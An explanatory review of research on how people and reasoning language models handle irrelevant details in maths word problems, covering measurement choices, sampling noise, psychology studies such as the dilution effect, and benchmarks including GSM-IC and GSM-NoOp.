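# Do reasoning models filter irrelevant detail the way people do?

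## What counts as irrelevant and how filtering is measured

Tests of distraction measure how well a solver ignores facts that a problem doesn't need. Psychologists have long run these tests on people, and AI researchers now run them on reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Usually, a researcher takes problems with known answers, adds a sentence, a document or a label in a picture to each without changing the answer, and counts how many more problems the model gets wrong. The main difficulties are deciding what to add and interpreting the count.

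### Reasoning models and their training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Users first prompted models to write such chains by showing them a few worked solutions or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A *reasoning model* writes the chain without such prompting because its developers trained it to. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious structural difference between most of these models and earlier chat models. Developers start from a *base model*, and comparing it with the reasoning model shows what the extra training did.

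Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, whereas a *process reward* scores each step. For a maths problem, a few lines of code can compute the outcome reward by comparing the final number with the right one. However, a chain of reasoning that follows an irrelevant detail and then recovers to reach the correct answer gets the same outcome reward as one that ignores the detail throughout.

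A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. Developers turn these into reasoning models in much the same way, and sometimes build several from one base model. For example, the five reasoning models that Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### One problem in four versions

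Nearly all the experiments use a paired design, in which the model answers the same problem with and without the added content. This controls for the difficulty of the original problem, so a change in accuracy can be attributed to the addition, provided the correct answer has stayed the same. Here is a school problem treated this way, with 12 as the correct answer in every row.

| Version | Text |
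|---|---|
| Clean | A baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. She sells 30 of them. How many rolls does she have left? |
| Unrelated sentence | The same, plus: "The town library closes at six on Fridays." |
| On-topic clause with a number | The same, plus: "Five of the morning rolls are a little smaller than the rest." |
| False statement | The same, plus a note in the margin: "24 + 18 = 44." |

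The library sentence is *unrelated text*. It shares no subject with the question and contains nothing to calculate with, except perhaps the six. The clause about smaller rolls is an *on-topic distractor* because it concerns the right objects and includes a number that a careless solver can subtract to get 7. GSM-NoOp, a well-known set of altered school maths problems, relies on clauses like this.

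A *hard negative* goes further, because it is written to resemble useful evidence for the question. For the baker it might be "On Tuesday she had 9 rolls left at closing time", which answers a question almost identical to the one asked. The term is common in research on document search, where it refers to passages that look like the answer but aren't. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a misleading passage for each test question. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, presents the same 2,766 problems without noise, with these hard negatives, with random documents, and with random chat histories. The difference between an on-topic distractor and a hard negative is one of degree, and two researchers could easily classify the same sentence differently.

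The note in the margin, which says that 24 and 18 make 44, is *corrupted content*. A solver who accepts it gets 14 instead of 12. The details about the smaller rolls and Tuesday's leftovers may both be true, and accepting them doesn't change the answer. Corrupted content therefore tests whether a solver trusts false information, as well as whether it ignores irrelevant information.

Keeping the answer fixed takes more care than it seems to. If the clause had read "five of the morning rolls are burnt", a sensible reader might throw those five away and answer 7, and the experimenter would count this as distraction even though the question was ambiguous. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the problem or gave some other unintended benefit, which removed 2.7% of their data. Such a filter wouldn't necessarily catch an ambiguous clause like the one about burnt rolls.

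In images, distractors differ from *visual corruption*. A label added beside a diagram is a distractor, like the clause about small rolls. Blur, noise and compression are visual corruption, which makes an image harder to see without adding any meaning. A model that fails on a blurred chart may have lost the evidence it needed. Sun and colleagues designed their Distract-Bench images to separate the two.

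### The same result under four measures

Suppose adding a distractor lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%. The *accuracy drop*, clean accuracy minus accuracy with the added content, is 9 percentage points. The *relative drop* is that difference divided by clean accuracy, or 10%. *Relative robustness* is accuracy with the added content divided by clean accuracy, or 0.90. The error rate rises from 10% to 19%, which is 1.9 times as many errors. All four figures describe the same result, but a 10% relative drop in accuracy sounds smaller than a near doubling of errors.

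The choice matters more when models differ in ability. Put a weaker model next to the first one:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with distractor | 81% | 41% |
| Accuracy drop | 9 points | 9 points |
| Relative drop | 10% | 18% |
| Relative robustness | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Rise in errors | 1.9-fold | 1.18-fold |

The two models have the same accuracy drop, but the stronger one has higher relative robustness and the weaker one has a smaller proportional rise in errors. None of these measures is right in general. The rise in errors matters to someone who must fix each mistake, but it is unstable when accuracy is near 100%, where a fall from 99% to 97% triples the errors. Relative robustness is unstable when accuracy is near zero, because losing a point or two can be a large share of the original accuracy.

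How to average scores over several tests is a further choice, and it can matter as much as the first. The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had the lowest clean score of the models compared and fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Both numbers are harmonic means over eleven datasets (eleven divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores), so the lowest scores affect them most. On one of the eleven, a retail tool-use test, this model fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of 0.8 makes up over 70% of the sum. The plain average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%. The harmonic mean without the retail test drops by about 51%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, the published relative drop is 38.3%, and the plain average drops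 by 29%. These effects are still large, but the 80% figure mostly reflects one weak model's result on one test that it could barely do even without the hard negatives.

### Why a control rerun

A language model usually samples its answers. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Some questions will therefore get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another, even when the prompt and settings are the same.

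Take a test of 500 items. With the distractor in place, 30 items flip from right to wrong and 10 flip from wrong to right. The net drop is 20 items, or 4 points. If *b* items flip to wrong and *c* flip to right out of *n*, the standard error of the drop is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which here is √39.2 / 500, about 1.25 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This is the paired formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for two models on the same questions, applied to one model in two conditions. The pairing does real work. If clean accuracy was 90% and someone compares 90% with 86% as though two separate sets of questions had produced them, the standard error is about 2.05 points and the interval just reaches zero.

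The rerun shows how much of the 30 and the 10 is due to chance. Suppose the model always gets 430 of the 500 items right, always gets 30 wrong, and has even odds on the other 40, for an average accuracy of 90%. If the clean test is run twice, on average 10 items will flip from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. An experimenter who counts only the flips from right to wrong would report 10 failures even with no distractor. The same method would report 30 failures in the test with the distractor, although the distractor caused only 20 of them.

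One-way counts like this are common. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed the names or number formats in 677 school maths problems, defines a flip as a correct answer that becomes incorrect. Sun and colleagues report, among other measures, *retention*, the share of items answered correctly when clean that stay correct afterwards. In the empty experiment above, retention is 440 out of 450, or 97.8%, because the 450 include some lucky guesses that were not repeated. Both measures are valid, but each needs the figure from a clean rerun beside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test, on two samples of the same model. It also resamples whole questions when it computes its errors, since variants of the same question are not independent. A study that adds five different distractors to each problem would need to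 do the same.

Setting the temperature to zero, as *Fragile Reasoning* did, reduces the variation in scores less than one would expect. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran identical configurations 30 times each and found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more. Miller advises against the practice because it can change the quantity being measured. In his example, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of success varies evenly between one third and one. Its expected accuracy is 67% at normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always succeeds on items it had a better than even chance of getting right.

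His remedy is to ask each question several times and average the results. If difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers removes more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. It finds across many pairs of models that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons, so distraction experiments can usually reduce the larger source of noise by collecting more answers per question.

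Small tests remain a problem because their scores can vary widely between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on popular maths sets, changing only the random seed used to sample answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of those sets has 30 problems, so a 9-point drop there amounts to fewer than three problems. They recommend at least ten runs before trusting an average.

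A clean rerun controls only for sampling. Models also react to harmless changes of wording, which Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed with medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, on triage questions with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase of similar size. The samples were small (100 cases), so a null result there means only that the study found no difference from a paraphrase, not that the change had no effect.

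The size of a distractor matters too. On one of the triage questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase touched more of the text. A fair test of whether resemblance hurts would therefore compare a hard negative with unrelated text of about the same length. Yang and colleagues use an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", as one of their harmless baselines. A distraction experiment could use such a sentence as the treatment, to test whether any extra text does damage, or as the control, to test whether misleading text does more.

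### Three senses of filtering

A model that still answers 12 has filtered the distractor in one of at least three ways. Its chain of thought may go straight from 24 + 18 to 42 and then to 12, without mentioning the small rolls. This is the closest a language model comes to *not noticing*, since it still processes the extra words. The model may instead write that five rolls are smaller, add that size doesn't affect the count, and move on, which is *noticing and setting aside*. The third way, *checking and rejecting*, best fits the false note. The model redoes the addition, gets 42, and discards the 44.

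Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the number of reasoning tokens may differ, because checking a remark uses tokens that overlooking it doesn't. Performance on new problems may differ too. A model that never registers side remarks will do well on the baker problem and badly on one where the side remark matters.

Besides accuracy, Sun and colleagues count how often a model's output mentions the distractor, and how often it does so and gets the answer wrong. The first count alone is a poor measure of harm. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned the distractor in 37.5% of its outputs and lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned it in 19.0% and lost 6.3 points. The second count is a better measure, but it can include outputs that mention the distractor and fail for another reason, such as an arithmetic mistake. Both counts also miss any distractor that sways the answer without appearing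 in the chain of thought.

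## How well people ignore irrelevant detail

Adults ignore irrelevant details well when they solve easy arithmetic problems. Schoolchildren become somewhat less accurate when a problem includes such details, though studies disagree on how much, and inattentive children are affected more than others. Irrelevant details can also interfere with learning from a lesson or judging another person. In those tasks it is harder to say that using the detail is a mistake, because people usually have good reason to assume that what they are told matters.

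### Word problems in school

*Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance Among Elementary School-Aged Children* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 69 studies of pupils in grades 1 to 6. Across the ten studies that compared problems with and without irrelevant information, pupils scored lower on average when it was included, with a Hedges' g of −0.59 (95% interval −0.91 to −0.27). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of −0.59 puts the average score with irrelevant information at about the 28th percentile of the scores without it. In the same analysis, g was −1.04 for problems whose key words suggest the wrong operation, such as "more than" in a problem that calls for subtraction.

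The true effects vary widely across the ten studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.47. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between −1.06 and −0.12, and roughly one in ten is zero or positive. These figures also come from the analysis that keeps outliers.

Irrelevant detail lowers older pupils' accuracy too. In *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984), Muth gave 200 sixth-graders problems modelled on those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US national test. Extraneous information lowered their accuracy, while complicated syntax had no significant effect, so the harm probably didn't come just from harder reading. Muth again found lower accuracy among 140 eighth-graders in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems* (1992). When pupils thought aloud, they revealed several misconceptions about how to solve word problems.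 A review, *Word problems*, attributes such errors to the belief that a solution should use every number in the text.

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language*, found a much smaller effect among 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6. One problem asked how many of 684 cyclists finished a race if 248 dropped out. The altered version added that the cyclists came from 10 countries. A two-step problem asked how much money Linda had left after earning four days' pay and buying a box of DVDs, and the altered version added the number of DVDs in the box. Each pupil solved problems of every type, and the stories and numbers rotated across versions of the test. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

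| Problem type | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, plain | 21.6 | 37.8 | 65.1 | 75.6 | 48.8 |
| One step, extra number | 18.5 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 73.1 | 45.0 |
| Two steps, plain | 8.8 | 24.7 | 49.6 | 64.1 | 35.6 |
| Two steps, extra number | 8.0 | 22.1 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 32.2 |

Pupils score between 0.8 and 7.5 points lower when a problem includes an extra number, in every grade and for both one-step and two-step problems. Relative robustness is 0.92 for one-step and 0.90 for two-step problems. But Hickendorff reports no significant effect (p = 0.42) and concludes that the extra number did not hinder the pupils.

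That conclusion seems too strong. The 3.8-point drop on one-step problems is about 0.12 standard deviations, a fifth of the meta-analysis's estimate. But pupils' two scores are highly correlated (0.867), which implies a standard error of only about 0.8 points for the drop, so chance differences between pupils are unlikely to explain it. The published test is stricter because it also treats the problems as a sample from all those a researcher might have written. There were only 16 problems of each kind, and they varied widely in difficulty, so the test can't establish that a new set would show the same drop. The data are consistent with either a small effect of irrelevant detail or none.

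There are also reasons to expect a small effect in this study. Dutch schools teach arithmetic through realistic situations, so these pupils had probably seen many kinds of word problems. Each altered problem contained only one extra number, which described something the question didn't ask about, such as countries. Hickendorff suggests trying problems with several irrelevant numbers.

### Which pupils struggle

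*The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on arithmetic problem solving* (Marzocchi, Lucangeli and colleagues, 2002) provides the clearest evidence that filtering is a separate difficulty. It compared 20 children whose teachers rated them as inattentive with 20 others of similar IQ, gender and schooling. The two groups did equally well on four problems that contained only the necessary information. On eight problems with irrelevant information, the inattentive children chose an inappropriate procedure more often, whether that information came at the beginning or the end. They therefore had trouble deciding what to calculate, and a second study found a less clear difference in calculation errors.

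That second study, with 19 inattentive children and 18 others, also found that irrelevant words disturbed the inattentive children more than irrelevant numbers did. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest that details rich in meaning are harder to suppress. However, Englert and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in 1987, with irrelevant numbers harming pupils' performance and irrelevant words having no effect. Groups this small are weak grounds for concluding that either kind is generally worse.

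Findings also conflict on whether the position of the irrelevant detail matters. Marzocchi and colleagues found no effect, but Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, found one among 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics. The effect remained after Wang accounted for arithmetic skill, reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and grade.

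*Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016) followed 701 second-graders from autumn to spring to see which abilities predicted success on word problems with and without irrelevant information. Arithmetic skill, language and working memory predicted success on both kinds. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find rules in patterns, predicted success only on problems with irrelevant information. This would make sense if children have to work out the structure of the situation before deciding which numbers are relevant.

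The finding is less secure than it sounds, because a predictor can be significant for one kind of problem and not for another even when the two relationships barely differ. Hickendorff compared the relationships directly in the Dutch sample and found no significant difference for nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.19), working memory or reading comprehension. But the Dutch pupils were older, and their problems may have required less of this work.

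### Adults and easy arithmetic

In 2010, Mattarella-Micke and Beilock reported that an irrelevant number could mislead adults if the story tied it closely to the main character. In one problem, an architect picks up 16 sketches and then takes a lift up 7 floors of 9 feet each. The solver has to multiply 7 by 9, but 16 might come to mind as a rival answer because it is their sum. People made more multiplication errors when the irrelevant number was the sum of the two numbers to be multiplied and the character picked up the objects rather than setting them aside. The two experiments had only 38 and 21 participants.

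Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *When Does the Story Matter?*, tested the same idea in two studies, with 205 and 359 university students, and rotated the stories across conditions. In one story, a wristwatch model either puts nail polish on five fingers or takes it off before two three-hour photoshoots. Whether the story associated the objects with the character or separated them made no difference in either study. Error rates over all the problems were 9.0% and 9.1%, respectively, in the first study and 8.7% and 8.8% in the second.

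The second study also replaced the irrelevant number with a word, so that the model painted "some" fingers instead of five. Students made errors on 5.4% of the multiplication problems with the number and 4.6% of those with the word. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04), but according to the Bayes factor, the data are about 7.7 times as probable if the number has no effect. The students also showed little sign of the predicted confusion. Only 10 of the 531 multiplication errors that the researchers could classify came from adding the numbers.

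Every version contained an irrelevant sentence, so the experiments measured the effect of its wording but not the effect of including it. The results therefore don't establish that adults ignore irrelevant text. The researchers also excluded everyone who scored below 50% (40 people in the first study and 64 in the second), and some of them may have been the most easily distracted. But the remaining students answered about 89% of the comprehension questions correctly, so they had probably read the stories rather than just searching for the numbers.

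Irrelevant detail can slow people down, which an analysis of errors alone would miss. In a 1974 experiment with 44 fourth-graders, irrelevant data slowed the pupils down but did not significantly increase their errors. The experiment may have been too small to detect a drop in accuracy. If its pupils had varied as much as Hickendorff's, the standard error of the drop would have been about 2.4 points, so a drop of 3.8 points would not have been significant. Overall, the studies of word problems show that irrelevant detail can make children less accurate, but they provide little evidence about time. Researchers measure time more often in laboratory attention tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

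### Interesting details in lessons

Students often have to judge for themselves what is worth remembering from a lesson, without a question like the one at the end of a word problem to show them what is relevant. Education researchers call interesting but irrelevant additions *seductive details*. In a series of experiments from 1998, Harp and Mayer added such details to a text explaining how lightning forms, and students remembered and understood less of the explanation.

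Later meta-analyses have found that the average effect is harmful, but their estimates of its size differ. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes one by Sundararajan and Adesope that covered 58 studies and more than 7,500 students. Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* summarises that meta-analysis's result as a small-to-moderate negative effect, with harm under most conditions. An earlier analysis by Rey (2012) found a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations for recall and 0.48 for *transfer* (applying the material to new problems). About a third of the experiments Rey analysed found no harm, and in some of those the details helped.

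*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* pools 177 effects from 50 studies and finds a pooled effect of only −0.16, which would put the average learner with the details at about the 44th percentile of learners without them. It finds the largest loss in comprehension and the smallest in transfer, whereas Rey found that transfer suffered more than recall. The analysis attributes the harm mainly to extraneous cognitive load, which is mental effort that doesn't help learning. By any of these estimates, the typical effect is smaller than the −0.59 for word problems, though the two aren't directly comparable because one measures what people learn from a text and the other measures whether they can solve a given problem.

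### When irrelevant facts weaken a judgement

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that people make strong predictions about a student's grades when they know only that the student studies very little (3 hours a week) or a lot (31 hours). When they also learn something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student keeps, their predictions move towards the average. Psychologists call this the *dilution effect*. They call facts that help with a prediction *diagnostic* and facts that don't *nondiagnostic*.

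This looks like a mistake under probability theory. Each new fact should multiply the odds that the student gets good grades by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact among students with good grades divided by its probability among the others. If keeping plants is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If 31 hours of study suggests a grade average of 3.6 and keeping plants suggests only the ordinary 3.0, a person who averages the two would wrongly predict 3.3.

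Nisbett and colleagues attributed the effect to people judging how closely the student resembles their picture of a poor student. Three hours of study fits that picture well, but each unconnected detail, such as playing tennis or keeping plants, makes the match less close. Peters and Rothbart refined this account with two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that dilution occurs when the added details make the person a less typical member of the category, and that it doesn't depend on the amount of irrelevant information. More typical details can remove the effect or even make predictions more extreme.

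Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether careful thought helps people ignore irrelevant detail. Some of their 160 students expected to have to justify their predictions to others. The students predicted the grades of a student called Robert and judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. The researchers counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group rated it as having no predictive value. They also checked that the facts were still uninformative in combination, and that people didn't take them as signs of an average student.

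Accountable students diluted their predictions more than the others. They also responded more strongly to additional useful facts, so accountability made them use more of the information without making them better at choosing it. Reluctance to make bold predictions wouldn't explain their stronger response to useful facts. But each condition had only 10 students, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

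Dilution itself also appears in larger samples. *The moral dilution effect* reports that, across four studies, 2,535 participants judged morally good and bad people less extremely when the descriptions included nondiagnostic facts.

### Why using an irrelevant fact can be reasonable

The calculation with likelihood ratios doesn't account for the speaker's choice of what to mention. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, conversation depends on cooperation, and one of its rules, the maxim of relation, is to say only what is relevant. Listeners constantly rely on this rule, so if a friend recommending a flatmate mentions that he keeps forty plants, the listener will wonder whether the plants are a problem. The number of plants may not indicate whether he pays his rent, but the friend's decision to mention it could. Igou, in *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given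 information*, argues that such rules guide whether and how people use what they are told, and that some apparent biases result from this.

If dilution happens because people assume the information they are given is relevant, it should disappear when they stop assuming this. Igou and Bless tested this prediction in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*. Participants read positive or negative information about a product, with or without nondiagnostic details. These details diluted their judgements unless the experimenters called the information's relevance into question.

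Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data, found weak support at best for the original account, and preferred a motivational explanation. *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) defends the original account and describes limitations of Kemmelmeier's. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might or might not be useful and that they were free to ignore it, and dilution occurred anyway. This counts somewhat against a purely conversational explanation, but not decisively, since participants may still have assumed that a researcher wouldn't supply four facts about Robert for no reason.

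The conversational account matters for distraction tests even if it explains only part of the dilution effect. A pupil who reads that five of the baker's rolls are smaller may reasonably wonder why the teacher mentioned it. If the pupil needed nearly every number in earlier problems, using this one is a sensible guess, even though it leads to the wrong answer. The same problem is easier for a solver who has been warned about trick questions.

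### Problems that have no answer

School pupils sometimes calculate with numbers simply because they are there. In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?*, IREM de Grenoble, a French group of mathematics educators, describes giving 97 young primary pupils this problem: a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? Seventy-six of them used the numbers to calculate an age. The problem differs from the usual distraction test because every number is irrelevant and no calculation gives the right answer.

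Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) describe the usual explanation in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. A careful solver first pictures the situation and then turns it into a calculation. A pupil can often skip the picture and go straight from the numbers and key words to an operation, which works for most school problems. The pupil may know that 36 makes no sense as an answer to this question, but believe that they are expected to give a number in a maths lesson. *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles* (1994) examines 10- and 11-year-olds' answers to impossible problems, and also considers the unspoken contract between a pupil and a teacher or experimenter.

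More schooling doesn't necessarily end the habit. The Colorado Department of Education describes a "compulsion to calculate" and says that some studies, though not all, find it gets worse with age as children come to see mathematics as a collection of rules. Experience may therefore help pupils with familiar problems but also strengthen assumptions that mislead them on new ones.

Rejecting a whole problem also seems harder than leaving out one number. Jiménez and Verschaffel gave children in grades 1 to 6 four unusual problems that each violated a common belief about school mathematics. The children answered the unsolvable problem correctly 18.3% of the time, and a problem with several solutions 30.3% of the time. Across all four problems, 37.9% of answers were correct, so the average for the other two was about 51%. One of those two tested the belief that a solution must use all the numbers.

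## One extra clause in a school maths problem

Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering systems. Two well-known later tests use altered versions of GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. GSM-IC (2023) adds a sentence to each problem, often about a neighbour or relative whom the question doesn't concern. GSM-NoOp (2024) adds a clause about the things the solver has to count. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The argument over GSM-NoOp continues, however, because it is about whether the added clauses are irrelevant at all.

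### Sentences built from templates

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems that a model could already solve with at least one style of prompt. They inserted one sentence just before the question, using templates that varied whether the sentence shared the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. The combinations gave 58,052 altered problems. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

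In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Claire is 18 now, so Jessica is 24. According to the added sentence, twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. This makes him only 14 years older than Claire, which is odd, but the solver doesn't need his age.

Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, using a sample of 4,000 altered problems. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model solved 95% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. With *least-to-most* prompting, in which the model first splits the problem into smaller questions, it solved 94% of the clean problems and 77.5% of the altered ones. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it solved fewer problems when the added sentence was on-topic (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%).

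The model sometimes went wrong even when it left the irrelevant number out of its calculation. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and wants enough for a year, so she needs six bars, which cost $48. The added detail is that her neighbour buys new shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model used the 10 and reached $960. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it copied out the sentence about the neighbour, ignored the 10, and multiplied $8 by 12 as though each bar lasted a month.

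The best-known result is that the model solved all variants of only 18% of the 100 problems (19% of the 94 it solved without the extra sentence), even with least-to-most prompting, which gave the highest score. With chain-of-thought prompting, the figure was 6%. This measure is demanding because the sample contained about 40 variants of each problem, and one mistake was enough to fail. A solver with an independent 95% chance of success on each variant would pass all 40 only 13% of the time. Average accuracy is a better guide to how often one sentence misleads the model.

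### Voting, warnings and rewriting

Shi and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the harm. One was *self-consistency*, in which they sampled 20 solutions and took the most common final answer. Another was an instruction at the start of the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

| Prompt | Average accuracy with the extra sentence (%) | Problems solved under every variant (%) |
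|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 | 6 |
| Chain of thought, with the instruction | 77.8 | 15 |
| Chain of thought, with 20 votes | 88.1 | 30 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 | 18 |
| Least-to-most, with the instruction | 80.6 | 25 |
| Least-to-most, with 20 votes | 93.4 | 45 |

Voting helped most. For 99.7% of the altered problems, at least one of the 20 solutions was right, so the model could nearly always find the answer but didn't do so reliably. Voting also raised least-to-most accuracy on the clean problems from 94% to 99%, so part of the gain is unrelated to distraction, but relative robustness also rose, from 0.82 to 0.94.

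The instruction recovered about 5 of the 23 points that the chain-of-thought prompt had lost. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the prompt's one worked example helped about as much, and lowered scores on ordinary GSM8K problems by at most about a point. With a second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the instruction made almost no difference to least-to-most prompting (76.3% without it, 76.7% with it).

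A more drastic remedy is to remove the irrelevant text before solving the problem. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (IS SOMETHING YOU MIGHT NEED TOO)*, had Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat rewrite the prompt to keep only text related to the question, then answer from that version alone. On GSM-IC problems with on-topic sentences, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent gain. In one problem about how much candy Mary has, the added detail was that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. The model mixed the books in with the candy and answered 328. After rewriting the problem without Max, it correctly answered 25.

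Removing the original prompt seems to help. In a separate test, Weston and Sukhbaatar added a user's opinion to trivia questions. Accuracy was 80.3% when the model answered from the rewritten text alone and 74.5% when it also had the original. But if the rewrite leaves out a detail the problem needs, the model can't recover it.

### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to get 5,000 problems. GSM-NoOp adds a "seemingly relevant but ultimately inconsequential" clause to these problems.

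In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, and 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, then wrote that it needed to subtract the five smaller kiwis, which left 83 for Sunday and 185 overall. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, made the same mistake.

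Scores fell for every model in the study. These are six of the 25, in percent:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 0.22 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 | 0.28 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 0.66 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 0.70 |
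| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 0.83 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 65%" seems to be in percentage points, measured from scores on the original GSM8K test. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on that test to 18.0% with the clause, a drop of 65.7 points, or 78% in relative terms. Mirzadeh and colleagues also note that recent models declined more than older ones, but the older ones often scored too low to fall far. Gemma 2B, for example, scored only 8.2% without the clause.

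Extra length doesn't explain why the stronger models' scores fell. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version of the problems with two additional clauses that the solver needs, so they are harder as well as longer. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on these and o1-preview 94.0%, both far above their scores with a single unneeded clause.

### From wrong answers to pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues infer from these results that the models probably don't reason formally, and that what they do is closer to sophisticated pattern matching. Set out step by step, the argument is roughly this:

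1. The clause doesn't affect the answer, so a solver who understands the problem will leave it out.
2. When researchers add the clause, models get far fewer problems right.
3. The models go wrong by turning the clause into an operation, as if they had matched it to training problems in which a similar clause called for one.
4. Worked examples don't fix this, so the models haven't simply misunderstood the task.

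GPT-4o's 31.8-point drop is not in doubt. Its standard error is only about 5 points, even if the 5,000 problems count as only 100 independent ones because they come from 100 templates. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) criticised Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics, but their dispute is about the much smaller differences that appear when only names and numbers change.

The claim about operations rests on sample answers. Besides subtracting small fruit, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. They seem to have learned this from school problems, but that explanation is a guess. Mirzadeh and colleagues say only that the training data "potentially" contained similar examples.

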